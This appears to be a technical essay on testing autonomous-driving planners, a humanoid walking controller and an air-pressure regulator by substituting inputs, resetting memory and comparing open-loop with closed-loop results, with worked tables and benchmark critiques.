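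The camera images from these drives do contain information that a planner can use. Li and colleagues tested a version of VAD trained without data on the car's motion, and blanking its cameras raised the error from 1.25 to 4.33 metres. The standard VAD could reduce its error more quickly by using the motion data. The car drives straight on in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, and a small network that received only the motion data and the command reached an error of 0.35 metres, slightly better than VAD with all its cameras.

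Anyone who replaces a sensor also has to find every place where its signal enters the controller. Some versions of VAD and another planner, UniAD, received motion data in the stage that processes the images, although researchers had described them as working without it because the final planning stage received none. VAD's error was 0.72 metres with motion data only in the image-processing stage and 1.25 metres with no motion data at all.

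### Checking for extrapolated speed

A simple explanation for the speed results is that VAD assumes the car will carry on at the speed it reads. If the true speed is v and the planner reads kv, its plan after t seconds is wrong by

|1 − k|·v·t.

The error at zero speed should then be twice the error at half speed or at 1.5 times the speed. We can check this at each of the three time points for which the paper gives errors.

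| Speed input | Error at 1 s (m) | Error at 2 s (m) | Error at 3 s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 0 | 3.81 | 6.19 | 8.48 |
| Half of the row above | 1.91 | 3.10 | 4.24 |
| × 0.5 | 1.95 | 3.20 | 4.41 |
| × 1.5 | 1.94 | 3.20 | 4.47 |

The prediction is within about 5% everywhere, and the planner's ordinary error could account for the small excess.

The errors at zero speed are probably running averages over all the planned points up to each time, though the paper doesn't state whether the three-second figure is an average or the error at that moment. A car at constant speed covers three times the distance in three seconds that it covers in one, but the error grows only 2.2 times. If the points are half a second apart, the average distance covered at speed v is 0.75v for the first second, 1.25v for the first two and 1.75v for all three, which is a growth of 2.3 times. Dividing the errors by 0.75,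 1.25 and 1.75 gives speeds of 5.1, 5.0 and 4.8 metres per second, a believable average for city traffic.

Li and colleagues also set the speed to 100 metres per second (360 kilometres per hour), far outside anything in the planner's training data. If the planner extrapolated this false speed while the car was travelling at 5 metres per second, the running averages of its error would be 71, 119 and 166 metres. The reported errors are 113, 206 and 306 metres, so the plans are even longer than the false speed would justify. Extrapolation therefore explains the errors only at ordinary speeds.

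A rule that continues straight ahead at the present speed had an error of 0.83 metres, more than twice VAD's. VAD makes useful corrections to that straight path, but the small network with no cameras makes them too.

The speed rows alone don't support Li and colleagues' view that such strong sensitivity to speed is a considerable safety risk. A car moving half as fast will cover about half the distance in the next three seconds, so a sound planner with no other source of speed should shorten its plan by half. Given a false reading, it would make the same 3-metre error as VAD. A plan that stayed the same would be more worrying. One could argue that VAD should have noticed the conflict between the speedometer and the moving images, but that is a separate requirement, which someone would have to specify first.

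The result with blank images is the most informative because the expected response is clear. Only the cameras can show a parked lorry or a bend in the road, so a planner that loses them should slow down or at least plan much worse. But VAD's plans hardly changed on average.

### What newer planners do

Unlike VAD, a newer planner tested on the same dataset depends on its camera images. In *Bridging Past and Future* (2025), blanking those images raised the planner's error from 0.59 to 2.76 metres and its collision rate from 0.09% to 1.83%. But *MAP* (2025) reports that switching off the outputs of whole modules in its baseline planner had little effect.

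NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, drops the easiest scenes and scores a four-second plan in a short simulation, with points for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) tested whether a high score still requires a view of the traffic. DrivoR, a leading planner, scored 93.7 with its camera features and 72.9 without them. They then gave it stored features from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot and trained it a little further. With no camera input from the current scene, this version scored 91.1, slightly more than the planner ReCogDrive scored with a working camera (90.8).

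The motion data partly explain this. When the planner stopped correctly at a red light it could not see, the car was usually already braking when the test began, so the recorded speed and acceleration reflected the human driver's reaction to the light. Speed is a legitimate measurement, but in open-loop tests it is also a proxy for that reaction. Because the further training produced a new policy, the score of 91.1 shows what NAVSIM rewards but does not establish what the original DrivoR relies on. Löwens and colleagues found much larger drops on two closed-loop benchmarks.

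A more precise replacement changes a single object. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into real scenes, in the path the car had taken. They changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow. They then compared each planner's plans with and without the object, and checked both against the obstacle. The table shows results for six planners on 3,228 NAVSIM scenes in which the car would have reached the obstacle after two seconds. A plan counts as safe if the car stays on the road and causes no collision.

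| Planner | Extra safe plans, standing pedestrian (percentage points) | Extra safe plans, stationary car (percentage points) | Change in impact speed, standing pedestrian (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 17.6 | 28.8 | −4.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 12.3 | 22.4 | −2.5 |
| DriveWAM | 2.1 | 5.6 | −0.9 |
| AutoVLA | 1.0 | 3.3 | −0.2 |
| SimWAM | 0.7 | 2.3 | −1.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 1.9 | −1.2 |

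ReCogDrive, which scores above 90 on NAVSIM, avoided the pedestrian in only 0.4% more scenes than it would have without seeing one. The inserted objects were easy to recognise, since an ordinary detector found them in 99.3% of the front-camera images. Excluding scenes where even hard braking could not have prevented a collision made little difference. After brief extra training on edited scenes, ReCogDrive braked much better, even for objects it had not seen before, so its poor reaction was not due to a limit of its design.

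Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, looked more closely at Alpamayo 1.5, which writes out its reasoning before it plans. On 120 recorded clips, they removed one source of information at a time and measured how far the plan moved from the one made with all inputs, which avoids the problem with Li and colleagues' error measure. They measured shifts along the road and across it separately. Along the road, removing the record of the car's recent motion shifted the plan roughly ten times as far as blanking the cameras. Relative to removing the motion record, blanking the cameras had a much larger effect across the road than along it. A single score would have hidden that the planner largely ignores its cameras when choosing a speed but uses them to steer.

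In simulated scenes with an obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it. Yet a simple classifier using the planner's internal image features could detect whether an obstacle was there almost without error, so the information had reached the network but had too little effect on the plan. Cercola and colleagues also found that in real drives, the length of the plan correlated with the car's speed (0.645) but not with the distance to the obstacle (0.009). This is weaker evidence, because most of the obstacles were cars parked at the kerb and nobody needed to brake for them, so a good planner could produce much the same numbers.

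### Keeping, resetting or replaying memory

When a policy has memory, changing its current input does not change the information it has already stored. A test result is therefore incomplete unless the tester states what happened to the memory. This information is missing for the compressed-air sweep.

Suppose a policy for the air tank smooths its pressure reading. At every step it computes

m_new = 0.9·m_old + 0.1·(pressure reading)

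and sets the compressor load to 0.5 − 2(m_new − 8), limited to between 0 and 1. The pressure has been steady at 8 bar, so m is 8 and the load is 0.5. The tester now raises the reading to 8.1 bar.

| Treatment of the memory | m without and with the change | Load without and with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Kept from the run | 8.00 and 8.01 | 0.50 and 0.48 |
| Reset to zero | 0.80 and 0.81 | 1 and 1 |
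| Replayed with the last 20 readings raised | 8.00 and 8.09 | 0.50 and 0.32 |

Keeping the memory shows how the policy reacts to a sudden glitch. This policy barely reacts, which is the purpose of smoothing. Replaying a stretch of changed readings shows how the policy responds to a lasting rise in pressure, and that response is nine times as large. Resetting the memory to zero makes the policy act as though the tank were almost empty, so it runs the compressor at full load whatever the gauge reads. A tester who reset the memory to get a clean comparison would wrongly conclude that this policy ignores pressure.

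A reset is still useful for showing how the controller behaves at startup, and it can show whether the stored state matters at all. But clearing the network's state may not remove all of the controller's memory, because many policies receive their own previous action as an input, and the driving planners receive a record of recent motion. In a replay, the tester has to decide whether to feed in the recorded actions or the ones the policy would have taken after the change.

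### A walking humanoid

*Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*, a September 2026 preprint by Guan, Zhao, Zhang and Lyu, is unusually explicit about all this. It tests one trained policy on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The policy computes targets for 15 leg and waist joints 50 times a second. It receives 82 numbers, which cover the body's orientation and turning rate, the joints, the movement command and the previous action. The main network stores 3,609 numbers between steps. A separate branch with its own memory processes images from a depth camera, which measure distance.

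They recorded 21 walks of up to 12 seconds over seven kinds of ground and saved the policy's complete state once a second, 252 states in all. At each one they made six substitutions separately: three artificial depth images, a zero memory in the depth branch, a zero memory in the main network, and zeros for all 82 body and command inputs. The sensitivity to a substitution I in the state ξ is

Δ = ‖π(I(ξ)) − π(ξ)‖∞,

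the largest change in any of the 15 outputs. The policy multiplies its outputs by 0.25 to get joint angles in radians, so a Δ of 1 moves one joint's target by about 14 degrees.

| Substitution | Median Δ | As a joint angle |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three depth images | 0 | 0° |
| Zero memory in the depth branch | 0 | 0° |
| Zero memory in the main network | 2.436 | 35° |
| Zeros for body and command inputs | 1.507 | 22° |

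The zeros for depth are exact in all 252 states. The median for the main memory excludes the first state of each walk because that memory is zero there.

They also ran the robot in closed loop and cleared the main memory before every step. The intact policy had succeeded in 19 of the 21 walks. With the memory cleared, it succeeded in none, and every walk ended within 1.3 seconds.

The depth branch ends in units that output zero for any negative value, and its output stayed at zero through all 37,785 steps of the intact walks, which explains the depth result. But the robot only ever received a constant artificial depth image. Each substitution also lasted a single step, with the branch's memory either left unchanged or started from zero. A stronger signal might build up over a second or two of changed images, as the smoothed pressure does. Ruling that out would require replaying a longer stretch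 with different images.

The memory result is also ambiguous, since the robot may have fallen because it lost information about its stride or because its commands were too weak. At every step, each unit in the main network moves a fraction α of the way from its old value to a new one, with α between 0.15 and 0.71. If the input is steady, a unit gets close to its final value after several steps, but a unit that restarts from zero every time only reaches the fraction α of it. With α = 0.3, for instance, the signals would be less than a third of their normal strength even if the network never needed to remember anything. The reset also cuts the exchange of signals between units, according to the preprint.

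One could separate the two by holding the present input fixed, updating the network's state until it stops changing, and then using that state for the next action. This would remove information about the past but keep the signals at full strength. If the robot still walked, it would not need any information about the past from its memory.

### A gauge that reads 0.1 bar too high

In closed loop, a correct response can produce a result that looks like a failure. Take the factory's 5 cubic metres of compressed-air storage, in which each extra cubic metre of free air raises the pressure by about 0.2 bar. Demand is steady, the target is 8 bar, and a simple regulator sets the supply to

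q = q₀ + K·(8 − r),

where r is the gauge reading, q₀ equals the demand, and K is the strength of the response. The pressure is at 8 bar when the gauge develops a fault and starts to read 0.1 bar too high.

As with the integral controller described earlier, the pressure falls until the gauge reads the target again, so the true pressure settles at 7.9 bar. A tester who looked only at the tank would record that the controller missed its target by 0.1 bar, but it responded correctly to the reading it had. A better gauge or a second one would fix the error.

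The final shift is 0.1 bar whatever the value of K, as long as the regulator responds in the right direction and the loop is stable. The outcome therefore can't distinguish a good regulator from a feeble one, although the speed of the change can. After t seconds, the pressure has moved by

−0.1·(1 − e^(−0.2Kt)) bar.

The table compares four policies. In the third, the supply always equals a forecast of demand, which is correct here.

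| Policy | Immediate change in supply (m³/s) | Pressure change after one minute (bar) | Final pressure change (bar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound regulator, K = 0.05 | −0.005 | −0.045 | −0.1 |
| Feeble regulator, K = 0.005 | −0.0005 | −0.006 | −0.1 |
| Follows the forecast, ignores the gauge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong direction, K = −0.05 | +0.005 | +0.08 | Rises until something limits it |

The immediate change in supply ranks the four policies sensibly because the tester can compare it with a response calculated beforehand. The pressure after one minute gives a misleading ranking, with the policy that ignores its gauge first and the sound regulator below the feeble one. If the forecast is 0.001 cubic metres per second too high, the policy that ignores its gauge lets the pressure rise by 0.1 bar about every eight minutes and never corrects it.

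### When feedback hides a wrong response and when it amplifies one

An action difference measures how the policy responds to a changed input, while a closed-loop outcome also depends on how the rest of the system reacts. In the tank, feedback hides the weak response because the regulator has enough time to correct the pressure anyway. Feedback amplifies the response in the wrong direction because each rise in pressure leads the regulator to increase the supply, which raises the pressure further.

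In driving, for example, VAD's errors were almost the same when its speed input was halved (3.19 metres) and when it was multiplied by 1.5 (3.20 metres). In nuScenes each new plan starts from where the human driver really was, so errors can't build up. But suppose a car follows a planner that always continues at the speed it reads, and the car reaches the planned speed before the next plan. If the reading is always half the true speed, the car slows to 3% of its original speed after five plans. If the reading is always 1.5 times the true speed, the car ends up going more than seven times as fast as it started. Errors of similar size in open loop can therefore have opposite effects once the car follows the plans. If the unit that carries out the plans uses the same faulty speedometer, however, it holds the false reading constant, and the true speed doesn't change.

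A planner that brakes too little for an obstacle can hit it even though feedback gives it many chances to correct itself, because it runs out of distance before its small responses add up. Cercola and colleagues tested this with Alpamayo 1.5 in 24 reconstructed scenes. When they placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead, the share of drives with a frontal collision rose from about a quarter to about four fifths, although gentle braking would have been enough to stop. In a stricter test, a car already in the scene came to a halt. In the 24 scenes where the planner had to brake to avoid it, the planner slowed by about 2 metres per second and still hit the car in 13. It hit none when they steered its plans using the obstacle's exact position, without changing the network's weights.

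The same input can help or harm a planner depending on whether training included feedback. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) note in *DriveMLP* that an earlier planner trained on recordings scored nearly ten points lower in closed loop when it also received data on the car's motion. The same data improved their own planner, which learned by driving in a simulator with a reward for staying close to the human's path. They think closed-loop training teaches a planner to use the data correctly, which is consistent with causal confusion. On a test with reacting traffic, the same network scored 32.4 when trained to copy recordings and 86.5 when trained in the simulator. These scores show how much the training method matters, but they don't isolate the effect of the motion data.

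Closed-loop scores can also reward the wrong behaviour, most often standing still. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that the comfort score of Bench2Drive, a widely used driving benchmark, correlated at 0.97 with the time a car spent stationary. Open-loop safety scores have the same flaw. VAD's plans hit the fewest kerbs when its speed input was zero, because the planned car hardly moved. When Cercola and colleagues repeatedly fed another planner, VaVAM, the same camera frame, its planned paths stopped running into obstacles because they had become too short to reach them. In the humanoid study, one walk counted as a success even though it ended more than 3 metres to the side, off the obstacle course.

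A tester can record both kinds of result in one closed-loop run. One copy of the policy controls the plant using the faulty reading, while a second copy receives the true reading at every step. The tester records the second copy's action but never applies it. For the sound regulator, the two actions differ by 0.005 cubic metres per second throughout the run, even after the supply has returned to its original value and the tank seems to have settled.

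If the policy has memory, the second copy should start each step from the running policy's memory. A second copy of the integral controller with its own memory would receive the true pressure of 7.9 bar, 0.1 below target, at every step and keep adding the shortfall to its running total. Its air command would keep growing while the running policy held the tank steady. The growing gap between the two commands would look like a very high sensitivity to a 0.1 bar error, but it would arise because the copy's commands never reach the tank and so can't correct the shortfall.
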